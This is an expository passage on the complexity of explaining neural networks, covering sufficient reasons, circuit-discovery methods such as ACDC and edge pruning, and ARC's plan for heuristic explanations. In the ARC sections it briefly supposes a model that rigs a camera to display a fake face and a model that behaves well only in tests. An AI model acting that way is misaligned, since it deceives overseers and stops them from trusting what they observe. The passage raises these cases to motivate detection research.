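Verification tools try to prove that a network's answer stays the same when some features are fixed and the rest can vary. A greedy method that releases features one at a time can use these tools to find a sufficient reason with no unnecessary features, using one check per feature. At a minute per check, a handwritten digit of 28 by 28 pixels would take 784 checks, or 13 hours, and a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels would take 50,176 checks, or 35 days. If a check runs out of time, the program can keep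 that pixel fixed. The final set still guarantees the answer, but it may contain unnecessary pixels.

Finding the smallest set for one decision is even harder. Bassan and colleagues note that it can require an exponential number of checks, so even a very fast verification tool would not make it feasible in general. They wrote in 2025 that researchers had mostly computed robust sufficient reasons for decision trees, collections of trees, linear models and small neural networks.

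### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Some hardness results also give a minimum running time for every method, and many of these rely on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). ETH is about 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether yes-or-no values for n variables can satisfy a list of conditions, each of which can be met in any of three ways. Under ETH, every method for solving 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some constant c above zero.

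In October 2026, OpenAI refuted the exponential time hypothesis (ETH). Lance Fortnow's post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, explains that the new algorithm's exponent grows in proportion to n log log n / √(log n), which is slightly slower than n. The algorithm can also count the solutions. *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) presents another refutation, which an internal Claude model discovered. Both companies have computer-checked proofs. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reports a simpler refutation that followed within about a month.

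Lower bounds on running time that assumed the hypothesis are no longer supported. One was for finding k points in a network that are all linked to one another. Under the hypothesis, the exponent of n in the running time had to grow in proportion to k. This may still be true, but it no longer follows from the old argument. The same applies to any lower bound for explanation searches that was derived from the hypothesis.

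The NP-hardness results in this section still hold, because their proofs translate one problem into another and don't use the hypothesis. They rule out fast methods only if P and NP differ, which is an open question. The new algorithm doesn't settle that question, because its running time grows faster than any fixed power of n.

The refutation doesn't by itself remove W[1]-hardness or W[2]-hardness either, since these are also proved by translations. It does remove the reason the hypothesis gave for believing that such problems aren't fixed-parameter tractable, but it doesn't provide a fixed-parameter method for them.

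It also does not make any explanation search faster in practice. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from the algorithm's settings that it tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. That number has more than 39,000 digits, and no computer could store such an input.

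## Finding the circuit behind a language model's behaviour

A sufficient reason shows which input features determine a model's answer, but not how the network computes the answer from them. To learn how, researchers look for a circuit, a subgraph of the network's internal connections that carries out one behaviour.

The standard test case is indirect object identification. Given "John and Mary went to the shop; John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, continues with "Mary". In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) report that earlier researchers found a circuit for this task by hand. It uses 26 of the network's 144 attention heads, components that copy information from one position in the text to another. Finding circuits by hand takes a lot of inspection, so Conmy and colleagues wrote a program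 to do the search.

### How many circuits there could be

GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block that processes each position in the text separately. Every component reads a running total of everything computed before it and adds its own output, so each component has an edge to every later one. A head reads the total three times, twice to determine which positions it attends to and once to determine what it copies from them, so each earlier component has three edges to it.

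If the input counts as a component, there are 31,320 edges into heads, 1,014 into MLPs and 157 into the output, for a total of 32,491. Conmy and colleagues report 32,923. The difference is exactly three per head, so they probably also count connections inside the heads.

A circuit can include or leave out each of the 32,491 edges, so there are 2³²⁴⁹¹ possible subgraphs, a number with 9,781 digits. The circuit researchers found by hand has 1,041 edges in Conmy and colleagues' version.

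### Removing edges one at a time

To score a circuit, a program switches off the edges outside it, usually by activation patching. For each prompt, the researcher writes a corrupted version that doesn't call for the behaviour, such as a sentence about Alice and Bob in which a third person, Charlie, hands over the milk, so that no name is repeated. The program replaces the signal on each edge outside the circuit with the signal that edge carries on the corrupted prompt. It then compares the next-word probabilities of the full and reduced networks using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the two sets of probabilities match and grows as they move apart.

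Conmy and colleagues' program, ACDC, is a greedy search that works backwards:

1. It starts with the whole network and a threshold chosen by the researcher.
2. It goes to the output and removes one incoming edge.
3. If the divergence rises by less than the threshold, the edge stays out for good. Otherwise, the program puts it back.
4. It repeats this for every other edge into the output, then for the edges into each earlier component, until it reaches the input.

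ACDC did well on several tasks that researchers had already studied by hand. For prompts like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a later year, all 68 edges it kept were in the circuit researchers had found. In a small model that completes Python documentation, ACDC found a better circuit than researchers had. Its circuit had 258 edges and a divergence of 0.33, while the attention heads that researchers had picked out, with all their connections, had 464 edges and a divergence of 0.83.

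For indirect object identification, one run of ACDC kept nine heads, all from the circuit researchers had found by hand. It left out the "negative" heads, which make the right answer less likely. With a lower threshold, ACDC kept 443 edges and included negative heads, along with heads that nobody had documented.

The results also depend on how the program removes edges. Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on a tiny transformer built by a compiler to reverse lists, so they knew the right circuit. They measured how well ACDC separated the circuit's edges from the rest, with 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for chance. ACDC got 0.2 when removed edges carried signals from corrupted inputs and 1 when they carried zeros. The search procedure was the same both times, so the low result came from how ACDC scored the removal of each edge.

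### Estimating every edge at once

ACDC runs the network at least once for each edge, which becomes slow in large models. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of every edge together. If a is an edge's signal on the original prompt, a′ its signal on the corrupted prompt and L the score, then

estimated effect = (a′ − a) · ∂L/∂a

The formula assumes that the score keeps changing at its initial rate, ∂L/∂a, all the way to a′. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) explains that the program needs only two forward runs, one on each prompt, and one backward pass to compute the gradients. The program then keeps the edges with the largest estimates.

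The estimates can be far off. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, compared the estimates with the real effects of patching and found a fairly weak correlation (R² = 0.27), with estimates about twice the real effects. For the edges with the largest errors, the score changed quickly at first and then levelled off, so extrapolating in a straight line from the initial change overestimated the effect.

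A variant called EAP-IG, based on Integrated Gradients, averages the gradient over several points between the original and corrupted inputs. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) uses EAP-IG because it approximates real patching more closely than plain EAP does.

### Learning a mask

Edge pruning, which Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, turns the choice of edges into a problem for gradient descent. Each edge gets a mask value m between 0 and 1, and carries the signal

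m × (original signal) + (1 − m) × (corrupted signal)

The program adjusts all the masks together to keep the output close to the full network's while switching off as many edges as possible. At the end, every mask must be 0 or 1, and the edges whose masks are 1 form the circuit.

Because the masks change together, this method can account for edges that matter only in combination, but it needs more computation. Bhaskar and colleagues used 32 high-end graphics processors for a model with 13 billion parameters, and acknowledge that EAP is faster on small datasets. Even very sparse circuits in large models can have hundreds of edges, which makes them hard for a person to interpret.

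Gradient descent on a mask can also settle on a poor answer, as it can with counterfactuals. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, avoid this by recording the network's activations on many inputs and using sparse linear regression to find which earlier components predict each later one. The regression has no inferior local optima, and the method needs no interventions on the network. On a benchmark with known circuits, it was about as accurate as the EAP methods and much faster. However, it doesn't guarantee a faithful circuit, because the regression selects components that predict later ones, not a subgraph that reproduces the behaviour.

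### Why an OR gate defeats these searches

Networks often contain more than one route to the same result. The simplest case is an OR gate, a component that switches on if at least one of its two inputs is on. Suppose both inputs are on for the original prompt and off for the corrupted one.

| First edge | Second edge | Gate's output |
|---|---|---|
| kept | kept | 1 |
| removed | kept | 1 |
| kept | removed | 1 |
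| removed | removed | 0 |

A program that tests each edge separately against the full network finds that neither makes a difference, so it discards both and the gate switches off.

ACDC keeps only one of the two edges. It removes the first edge it tests, since the output stays at 1, and then can't remove the other. Which edge it keeps depends only on the order of testing.

Edge attribution patching (EAP) can discard both edges into an OR gate. A network can compute this gate as 1 − max(0, 1 − x − y). When x and y are both 1, the expression 1 − x − y is −1, so a small change in either input has no effect and both gradients are zero. Averaging gradients as both inputs move together from 1 to 0 helps, because each gradient is zero for the first half of the way and 1 for the second, which gives each edge an estimate of size 0.5.

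Conmy and colleagues built a one-layer transformer containing an OR gate with two inputs. ACDC found one of the inputs, and a gradient-based ranking found neither. A mask-learning method found one input, plus some parts that had no role.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, propose running each search in both directions. The usual search starts from the original prompt and corrupts edges, while the reverse search starts from the corrupted prompt and restores them. Restoring either input of an OR gate switches it on, so the reverse search finds both. It has the opposite weakness with an AND gate, where restoring one input does nothing because the gate needs both. Edges found only by the usual search therefore belong to AND gates, edges found only by the reverse search belong to OR gates, and edges found by both have additive effects. Running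 both searches roughly doubles the computation, and their thresholds must match or some additive edges will end up in the wrong group.

Whether ACDC fails on the OR gate depends on what the researcher wants from the circuit. One input is enough to reproduce the output, so a circuit that keeps only one is faithful and as small as possible. But it is a poor guide to what would happen if someone disabled that input's edge in the real network, because the other input would still produce the output. When EAP drops both inputs, the resulting circuit is not faithful.

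### How large the failures are in real networks

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, measured how much ACDC's results depend on the order in which it removes edges. They ran it repeatedly on indirect object identification with the same threshold, changing only the order of the heads within each layer, which is arbitrary. The circuits had 353 edges on average and gave the right answer for about 91% of prompts. Of the 608 edges that appeared in at least one circuit, only 174 appeared in all of them. When zeros replaced the values carried by removed edges, the circuits were larger and agreed less, sharing only 302 of 6,951 edges.

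EAP has no order to shuffle, but the circuits it found changed when Chen, Jin and colleagues replaced the names in the prompts. Changing the names shouldn't affect how the network does the task.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that an attribution method, EAP-IG, missed better circuits. The paper studies a copying task in Pythia, a family of open language models. The model reads a random sequence such as "A B C D", then some unrelated words, then "A B C", and has to continue with "D". In the models with 410 million, 1 billion and 1.4 billion parameters, ACDC's circuits recovered 79% to 99% of the full model's accuracy. EAP-IG's circuits recovered 2% to 15%, although much better circuits of the same size existed, as ACDC's results prove. Bayat Makou and colleagues point out that EAP-IG ranks each edge separately, so the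 top edges may not connect into a working path.

That gap may not hold for other tasks. Bayat Makou and colleagues note that a version of EAP-IG had the best average performance on a public benchmark for circuit discovery. Comparisons also depend on how strictly researchers test a circuit. Many studies keep all the outgoing edges of every component in the circuit, including those the search rejected. In the Pythia experiments, this raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

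### Two circuits with almost nothing in common

Chen, Jin and colleagues then deliberately searched for different circuits. They found one by learning a mask, then searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges. They set the values carried by removed edges to zero, and counted an answer as right if the model gave the correct name a higher probability than the other name.

Both circuits for indirect object identification gave the right answer on every test prompt. One had 1,158 edges and the other 1,289, and they shared 96, or 4.1% of the edges that appeared in either. That overlap was small, but about twice the roughly 46 edges that two random sets of those sizes would share. On eight other tasks, pairs of accurate circuits shared 5% to 11% of their edges.

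The paper's theoretical argument is that there are too many subgraphs for good ones to be unique. If each edge adds a roughly fixed amount to the network's output, many of the more than 10²¹⁰⁰ possible sets of 1,158 edges chosen from 32,491 must add up to nearly the same total. Small differences between these totals don't change the answer if the right name scores clearly higher than the alternatives.

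The test was also lenient, because a circuit only had to choose between two names. Chen, Jin and colleagues found that a circuit of three edges could do this for 86.7% of prompts. Those edges run from the input through the first MLP to a single attention head and on to the output. That head is one of the negative heads that Conmy and colleagues describe, so the circuit may be using a shortcut. If the head lowers each name's probability according to how often the name appears, the repeated name's probability falls most and the circuit chooses the other name, with little of the computation that the hand-found circuit performs.

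Fewer circuits satisfy a stricter score. When edge pruning scored circuits only on choosing the right name, the least similar pair from different random starts shared 6.4% of their edges. The least similar pair shared 34% when circuits had to match the network's probabilities for every possible next word.

The circuits may also share a common core. Twenty searches with the overlap penalty produced circuits with about 930 edges each, and only 11 edges appeared in all of them. Those 11 edges alone gave more than 90% accuracy, and they included the three-edge circuit. Removing any one of the three edges from the full network left its accuracy at 99.8% or higher, while removing any two lowered it to about 31%. The network therefore depends on the three as a group, although no single edge is indispensable, as Chen, Jin and colleagues emphasise. However, they found accurate circuits without any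 of these edges when they treated the two possible orders of the names as separate tasks.

### Whether different circuits are different mechanisms

Bayat Makou and colleagues asked whether circuits that look different also work differently. They ran ACDC on the copying task with words from four frequency bands, from rarer to more common, and on a mixed control set. Three runs per set on each of five Pythia models gave 75 circuits.

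Circuits from different bands differed, but the differences were weak evidence of specialisation. Some edges appeared only for rare words and others only for common ones, but just 1% to 2% of these edges turned up again when the researchers repeated the search on new words from the same band. Adding these edges to the ones that all bands shared raised accuracy on other bands by 81% to 97% as much as on their own. In every model above 70 million parameters, the edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal signals between bands also left the behaviour intact.

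To check that these tests could detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow two separate rules, one for each of two cues. In six of these models, other experiments had already shown that the rules used different components, and the tests detected this difference. The tests could still have missed very small effects in Pythia, or specialisation at particular positions in the text.

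| | *All Circuits Lead to Rome* | *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* |
|---|---|---|
| Main network | GPT-2 small | five Pythia models, 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters |
| Main search | mask learning with a penalty for overlap | ordinary ACDC on different words |
| Signal on removed edges | zero | taken from a corrupted prompt |
| Average overlap between circuits | 4.1% for the pair above | 37% to 80%, depending on the model |

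Both papers, which have an author in common, conclude that a search doesn't return the one true circuit for a task, but they differ on what the alternatives are. Chen, Jin and colleagues describe them as competing mechanisms, while Bayat Makou and colleagues describe them as different samples of one mechanism. The results don't conflict, because Chen, Jin and colleagues infer separate mechanisms mainly from low overlap between edges, and the Pythia experiments show that circuits with different edges can perform the same computation. The Pythia finding doesn't automatically apply to GPT-2 small, though, because the overlap there was far lower and the search was designed to keep it low.

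### Whether many answers mean that the search failed

Many small subgraphs can reproduce the same behaviour, so a score based on reproducing the output can't identify the mechanism that the network uses. Any of these subgraphs is still a correct answer for someone who only wants a small circuit that reproduces the behaviour.

A better search wouldn't resolve the ambiguity over which circuit explains a model's behaviour. Bayat Makou and colleagues describe an experiment by Méloux and colleagues on networks small enough to search exhaustively. It found many circuits with no errors, and several valid interpretations of each. Because the search covered every candidate, the ambiguity came from the question and the score used to judge the candidates.

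Because the network is still available, researchers can require more of a circuit than matching outputs. They can require it to include every backup route, or test whether its internal signals can replace those of another circuit. They can also repeat the search and keep only the edges that most runs select, which raised accuracy by about five percentage points in the Pythia models.

A search may even find a circuit for a behaviour that the network doesn't have. Conmy and colleagues scrambled the weights of a small network so that it could no longer do its task, then searched for subgraphs that matched the original network's output. The mask-learning and gradient-ranking methods got somewhat closer to that output, especially when removed edges were set to zero. Because there are so many subgraphs to choose from, a search can partly create the behaviour it is meant to locate.

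### Which questions about circuits are hard

In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) worked out how hard it is to answer different questions about circuits. They proved their results for multilayer perceptrons, with circuits made up of single neurons instead of edges. The complexity classes and "fast" mean the same here as in the discussion of sufficient reasons.

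| Question | For one known input | For every possible input |
|---|---|---|
| Can some k neurons give the network's answer by themselves? | NP-complete | Σ₂ᴾ-complete |
| Can removing at most k neurons change the answer? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Can patching at most k neurons carry one input's answer over to other inputs? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Do some k neurons include at least one from every circuit that gives the answer? | NP-hard | NP-hard |
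| Does the answer survive the loss of any k neurons from a given group? | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
| How many circuits give the answer? | #P-complete | #P-hard |
| Which circuit gives the answer and has at least one neuron known to be essential to it? | fast | unknown |

It is also fast to find neurons that respond strongly to every input in one set and to none in another.

Finding a small circuit that gives a network's answer remains hard even if the network has few layers, inputs and outputs and only small weights. Approximation doesn't help in general either, because under standard assumptions no fast method can always come within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest circuit. Methods that are allowed to fail occasionally face similar limits. Checking whether an answer stays the same when neurons are removed is manageable, however, if the group of neurons in question is small.

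The last question in the table is fast because it asks for much less. Adolfi and colleagues call its answer a quasi-minimal circuit, and a program can find one by repeated halving:

1. It puts all the neurons in a list. Keeping the whole list gives the right answer, and keeping none of it doesn't.
2. It tries the first half. If that works, the program looks for a cut-off in the first half of the list. If not, it looks in the second half.
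3. It continues until it finds a point where the first m neurons work and the first m − 1 don't. The circuit is the first m neurons, and neuron m is essential to it.

With 32,491 parts, this would take about 15 tests. But the circuit may contain thousands of parts that it doesn't need.

Adolfi and colleagues use this to explain ACDC's mixed record. Because ACDC is fast, it is unlikely to solve the hard problems in general, but it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. These can look convincing on the prompts a researcher tested and still contain unnecessary parts or fail on other inputs. The explanation is plausible, but it relies on a worst-case result, and trained networks might have structure that makes the search easier. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility but think the experiments so far count against it.

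### Circuits that come with a proof

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, search for circuits whose faithfulness a program can prove. They offer guarantees of three types:

- **Inputs.** The circuit's output stays within a set distance of the network's for every input in a continuous region, such as all slightly altered versions of an image.
- **Patching.** The circuit's output stays close whatever signals the removed parts carry, as long as the network could produce those signals on inputs from a given region.
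- **Size.** The circuit is minimal in one of four senses.

To prove the guarantee about inputs, Hadad and colleagues join a copy of the circuit to the full network so that both receive the same input. A verification tool then tries to prove that their outputs never differ by more than the allowed amount. The search is greedy, like ACDC's, but it removes a part only if the tool can prove that the smaller circuit is still faithful.

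A toy network shows how the four senses of "minimal" differ. It has two input bits, x₁ and x₂, and six parts whose outputs it combines by exclusive-or. Part 1 outputs x₂, parts 2 and 3 each output x₁, parts 4 and 5 each output the exclusive-or of x₁ and x₂, and part 6 always outputs 0. Parts 2 and 3 cancel each other, as do parts 4 and 5, so the network outputs x₂.

| Type of minimality | What it guarantees | Example |
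|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | removing some particular part breaks the circuit | parts 1 to 5 |
| Locally minimal | removing any one part breaks it | parts 1, 2 and 3 |
| Subset-minimal | removing any group of parts breaks it | parts 2 and 4 |
| Cardinally minimal | no faithful circuit has fewer parts | part 1 |

The circuit with parts 1, 2 and 3 shows why testing one part at a time isn't enough. Removing part 2 or part 3 leaves an unwanted x₁ in the output, but removing both leaves part 1, which is correct by itself.

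One greedy pass produces a subset-minimal circuit if adding parts to a faithful circuit can never make it unfaithful. Ordinary scores don't ensure this, but Hadad and colleagues prove that it holds if the circuit has both the input and the patching guarantee, the patching region includes the input region, and any mixture of signals from that region also counts as possible.

To find the smallest circuit, the program instead looks for blocking sets, which are groups of parts from which every faithful circuit must include at least one. For example, if A and B form one blocking set and A and C form another, the smallest set that includes a part from each is A alone. Once the program has found every blocking set, the smallest set that includes a part from each is the smallest faithful circuit. If it has found only some of them, the size of that set is a minimum size for any faithful circuit. In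 some runs, the greedy circuit was exactly that size, which proved that it was the smallest.

Hadad and colleagues compared their greedy search with an ordinary one that checks faithfulness only on sampled inputs. The circuits were made of neurons for handwritten digits (MNIST) and image filters for the other three datasets. The proven circuits from the greedy search all stayed faithful throughout the region around their inputs, and the table shows how often the ordinary circuits did.

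| Image collection | Ordinary circuit: average parts | Ordinary circuits that stayed faithful | Proven circuit: average parts | Average time for proven circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| MNIST (digits) | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

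The ordinary search took less than a second. Its circuits failed because it had checked too few inputs, and adding an average of one to three parts fixed them. The slowest searches for the patching guarantee averaged 90 minutes.

These are small image networks of the kind used in competitions for verification tools, and the largest circuits averaged about 66 filters. Hadad and colleagues did not test a language model, and they acknowledge that current verification tools can't handle state-of-the-art networks. Even if a tool could check a circuit in GPT-2 small in one minute, a single greedy pass over the model's 32,491 edges would take about 23 days.

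## The Alignment Research Center's plan to search for explanations during training

Proofs about circuits are infeasible for large language models, partly because a proof has to cover every way the parts of a network might interact. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, proposes replacing proofs with a weaker kind of argument and starting the search for explanations when training begins rather than after it ends.

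Paul Christiano, executive director of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), made the case for this search in *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* His example is a model that predicts what a camera will show and often predicts a smiling human face. The model may be predicting that a person will be in front of the camera, or that the camera will be rigged to display a fake face. ARC wants an explanation specific enough to distinguish these two cases. People would not have to understand it, and it could be as large as the model, as long as another program could use it.

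### Arguments weaker than proofs

ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* calls the weaker argument a heuristic explanation. A heuristic explanation gives the best estimate on the assumption that a system has no structure except what someone has pointed out. For example, nobody has pointed out a pattern in the digits of π, so the estimate for the share of zeros is one in ten. If someone finds a pattern later, the estimate changes. A proof never needs revising, but it has to show that no hidden pattern could make its conclusion false, and the absence of structure is very hard to prove.

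A search also needs a way to score explanations, and ARC proposed counting surprise in bits. An event with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p). An explanation's score is its own surprise, roughly the number of yes-or-no choices it specifies, plus the surprise that remains once someone accepts it. A lower score is better.

ARC's worked example is a circuit of logic gates with eight inputs. Its upper and lower halves read the same inputs and feed a final OR gate. The circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of inputs. If each output were a coin toss, this result would be 256 bits of surprise.

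| Explanation | Its own surprise | Surprise that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR, which outputs TRUE three times in four | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a matching pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, each AND in one half corresponds to an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The last explanation shows that the lower half always outputs the opposite of the upper half, so one of them is always TRUE. The pattern of NOT gates lowers the total by less than a tenth of a bit, but the full explanation builds on it. A greedy search that required a substantial gain at every step would have stopped before finding the full explanation.

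With a formal definition of an explanation and a score like this, a program can compute how good each candidate explanation is, so finding explanations becomes a well-posed search problem. The search can still be hard, and ARC doesn't yet have a complete definition for large neural networks.

### Why the search might cost no more than training

Christiano begins with the size of the search space. GPT-3, a 2020 language model, has 175 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Suppose someone wants to explain why "happy" and "smile" tend to occur together in its output. If the explanation needs no more than 175 billion parameters, the space of explanations is no larger than the space of models.

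If 20 bits specify a model, a blind search has about a million models to try. If 20 bits are also enough to specify the model's explanation, there are about a million explanations to try. Finding both then takes about twice as long as finding the model alone, provided that scoring an explanation takes no longer than scoring a model.

Large networks are trained through many small changes rather than found by blind search, so Christiano restates the argument for a single step of local search. Suppose the search has already found a good explanation of the model after step N, and training then changes the model slightly. The argument requires that the explanation can be updated to explain the model after step N + 1 with a change no larger than the change to the model.

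Suppose training takes 1,000 steps and each step selects one of 1,024 possible changes, which takes 10 bits to specify. If updating the explanation also takes at most 10 bits per step, a search running alongside training tries at most 1,024 changes at each step, or about a million in total.

A search that begins after training has the final model but none of the intermediate explanations. The explanation it needs may be 10,000 bits long, which gives 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ candidates, a number with 3,011 digits. The search could try to build the explanation piece by piece, but as with the exclusive-or, there may be no sign that the pieces are right until most of them are in place. In a search during training, each new piece has to explain only the latest change to the model.

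Gradient descent is harder to analyse than local search, but Christiano thinks the argument would very plausibly extend to it. The assumption about each step is the weak point, because a small change to a model could make its old explanation wrong in many places at once, and the argument doesn't rule that out.

### Gliders in the Game of Life

Christiano gives a counterexample to the claim that explanations are no larger than models. The Game of Life is a grid of cells, each either alive or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. These rules take perhaps 200 bits to write down, but the only explanation for some regularity in the grid might be the behaviour of a particular pattern of 250 cells. If the pattern takes 250 bits to describe, a blind search for it has 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) times as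 many candidates as one for the rules.

A much smaller pattern, the glider, shows how a search could still succeed. A glider has five live cells and moves one square diagonally every four steps. Suppose two sensors are 25 squares apart on a diagonal, and each fires on 0.1% of steps. If the sensors fired independently, the second would fire 100 steps after the first on 0.0001% of steps. Instead this happens on 0.01% of steps, a hundred times as often, because gliders pass the first sensor and reach the second 100 steps later.

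Suppose the model that predicts the sensors starts with a random grid in which 10% of cells are alive, and then applies the rules. Gliders affect its predictions only because they keep forming by chance. In a random three-by-three block, a particular version of the glider appears with probability 0.1⁵ × 0.9⁴, or about once in 150,000 blocks. A search that generates random cells and applies the rules will therefore find gliders about as quickly as the model does. To fix the search, Christiano proposes letting it use as much computation as the model uses to simulate random cells.

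The revised conjecture is that finding an explanation is no harder than finding the model and running it. The conjecture can also cover the 250-cell pattern. If the pattern forms by chance often enough to produce a noticeable regularity, this kind of search can find it. If it almost never forms, it can't be the cause of the regularity. Christiano considered the conjecture plausible, but had neither a strong argument that it always holds nor a convincing counterexample.

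If the conjecture fails, there may be a deeper problem, which is that no efficient method can distinguish actions that keep people safe from actions that only make them look safe on camera. In that case, even perfectly labelled examples would not be enough to train a detector. Christiano therefore planned to study whether such a detector is always possible, and expected the answer to help with explanations as well.

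### The no-coincidence principle

How hard the search is matters only if there is an explanation to find. The mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed the no-coincidence principle, which holds that anything in mathematics that looks like an outrageous coincidence has a reason. For example, if 3s made up 11% of the digits of π instead of 10%, some fact should make this unsurprising, even if that fact didn't prove it.

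ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns the idea into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, in which different inputs always give different outputs. Each circuit takes and returns 3n bits. The coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros.

For n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. A random output has a 1 in 1,024 chance of ending in ten zeros, so about 1,024 of those inputs should give such an output. The chance that none does is roughly e⁻¹⁰²⁴, or 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵. Some circuits have the property for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns the ten final zeros into ones.

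ARC conjectures that a fast checking program can recognise such reasons. For every circuit with the coincidence, some advice of manageable length would make the program accept it, while for 99% of random circuits no advice would. If the figure were 100%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which would mean that short proofs always exist for this kind of claim. Because the conjecture allows some errors, the advice can be persuasive without being a proof.

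Under the principle, some odd facts may have no reason. Jacob Hilton, ARC's vice-president of research, considers possibilities that take 10 bits to specify and each have a 1% chance of being true. There are 1,024 of them, so about ten should be true by luck. Only coincidences that occur much more often than this require a reason.

For a neural network, the coincidence is that it predicts its training data far better than a network with random weights would. The principle implies that something in the network's structure accounts for this. ARC's plan also requires that the explanation be at most about as large as the network and that a program can find it. Even if such an explanation always exists, finding it could be as hard as finding a smallest sufficient reason in the worst case.

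In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano says it is very likely that all computational phenomena have good explanations, but he gives less than even odds that explaining a phenomenon is not much harder than finding the phenomenon.

David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, doubts even the first bet. One of his examples in *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*, a 2025 series of posts that ARC recommends, is the Hadamard conjecture. It states that for every multiple of four, there is a square table of that size, filled with +1s and −1s, in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expected this to be true, but ARC's researchers could find no simple argument for it. Matolcsi concluded that ARC was committed to believing either that the conjecture is false or that everyone has missed a simple explanation.

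### What the finished weights may not reveal

The usual way to estimate a model's average behaviour is to run it on random inputs and average the results, which is called sampling. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) uses sampling as a standard for judging explanations. Its matching sampling principle states that a program given the model's weights and a suitable explanation can do at least as well as sampling, using about the same computation. In the time needed to run the model 1/ε² times, the program should achieve an average squared error of at most ε² times the variance of the model's output. The program has to answer many different questions about the model, so the explanation can't just contain the answer to one of them.

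The program must also be mechanistic, a term that ARC hasn't fully defined. Roughly, it must never assume that unchecked inputs resemble checked ones. Suppose a model has 2ⁿ possible inputs and outputs 1 on each of the 100 that were tried, while the explanation gives no reason to expect an average output other than 0. Sampling would estimate the average as 1, but a mechanistic estimator would give 100/2ⁿ, because nothing in the explanation connects those 100 inputs to the rest. ARC wants this property because a model that behaves well on every tested input may behave differently on others.

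In the version of the principle that includes the search, an explaining program follows the training process and uses a comparable amount of computation. If both use the same amount, training with an explanation takes twice as much computation as training alone.

The training process can contain information that the finished model lacks. Suppose a program draws a million random networks and keeps the one with the highest average output. The high average comes from luck and selection, and the weights may contain no compact pattern that accounts for it. An explaining program that followed the process can report that the network was the highest of a million draws. Someone who receives only the finished network can measure its average but can't recover how many others the program rejected, so a search for the reason fails. The estimator has to rely on the explaining program's report because it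 has no quick way to check it.

Under standard cryptographic assumptions, models can contain structure that no efficient search of their finished weights can find. ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) treats this as a reason to follow training, since a program that records structure as it enters the weights doesn't have to extract it later. The cryptographic argument therefore doesn't rule out ARC's plan, but the plan may still take too much computation, because a complete log of training could be very hard to turn into a useful explanation.

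The explaining program also has to be present from the start of training. Matolcsi thought it could be fatal to the plan if a company were only giving further training to an existing model, unless the company agreed to train a new one from scratch.

### Matolcsi's objections and Christiano's replies

Matolcsi's main doubts concern models trained on real-world data. In 2026, after returning to ARC, Christiano replied in the comments that the plan had become much more definite since Matolcsi wrote.

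GPT-2, for example, continues "Barack" with "Obama". The two words go together because of American politics, but the network has only learned that the second usually follows the first. An explanation of the network must therefore take some facts as given. But if "the model behaves well whenever a prompt asks it to" can also be taken as given, the explanation is useless for detecting a model that behaves well only in tests. Matolcsi didn't know how ARC could separate the facts that can be taken as given from those that need explaining.

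Christiano replied that ARC had once expected to accept some facts about computation without explanation, such as a queen in chess being worth nine pawns. It now wants to explain everything in a purely computational system and to accept only facts about the data, preferring simple ones. For example, a tiny set of parameters can represent the fact that "Obama" follows "Barack". But "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself, so ARC would look for simpler facts that imply the behaviour.

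This rule is clearer than the one Matolcsi criticised, but ARC hasn't tested it. Another ARC researcher conceded in the same discussion that realistic applications can't avoid the problem, because any model that raises realistic safety concerns will have learned from real-world data.

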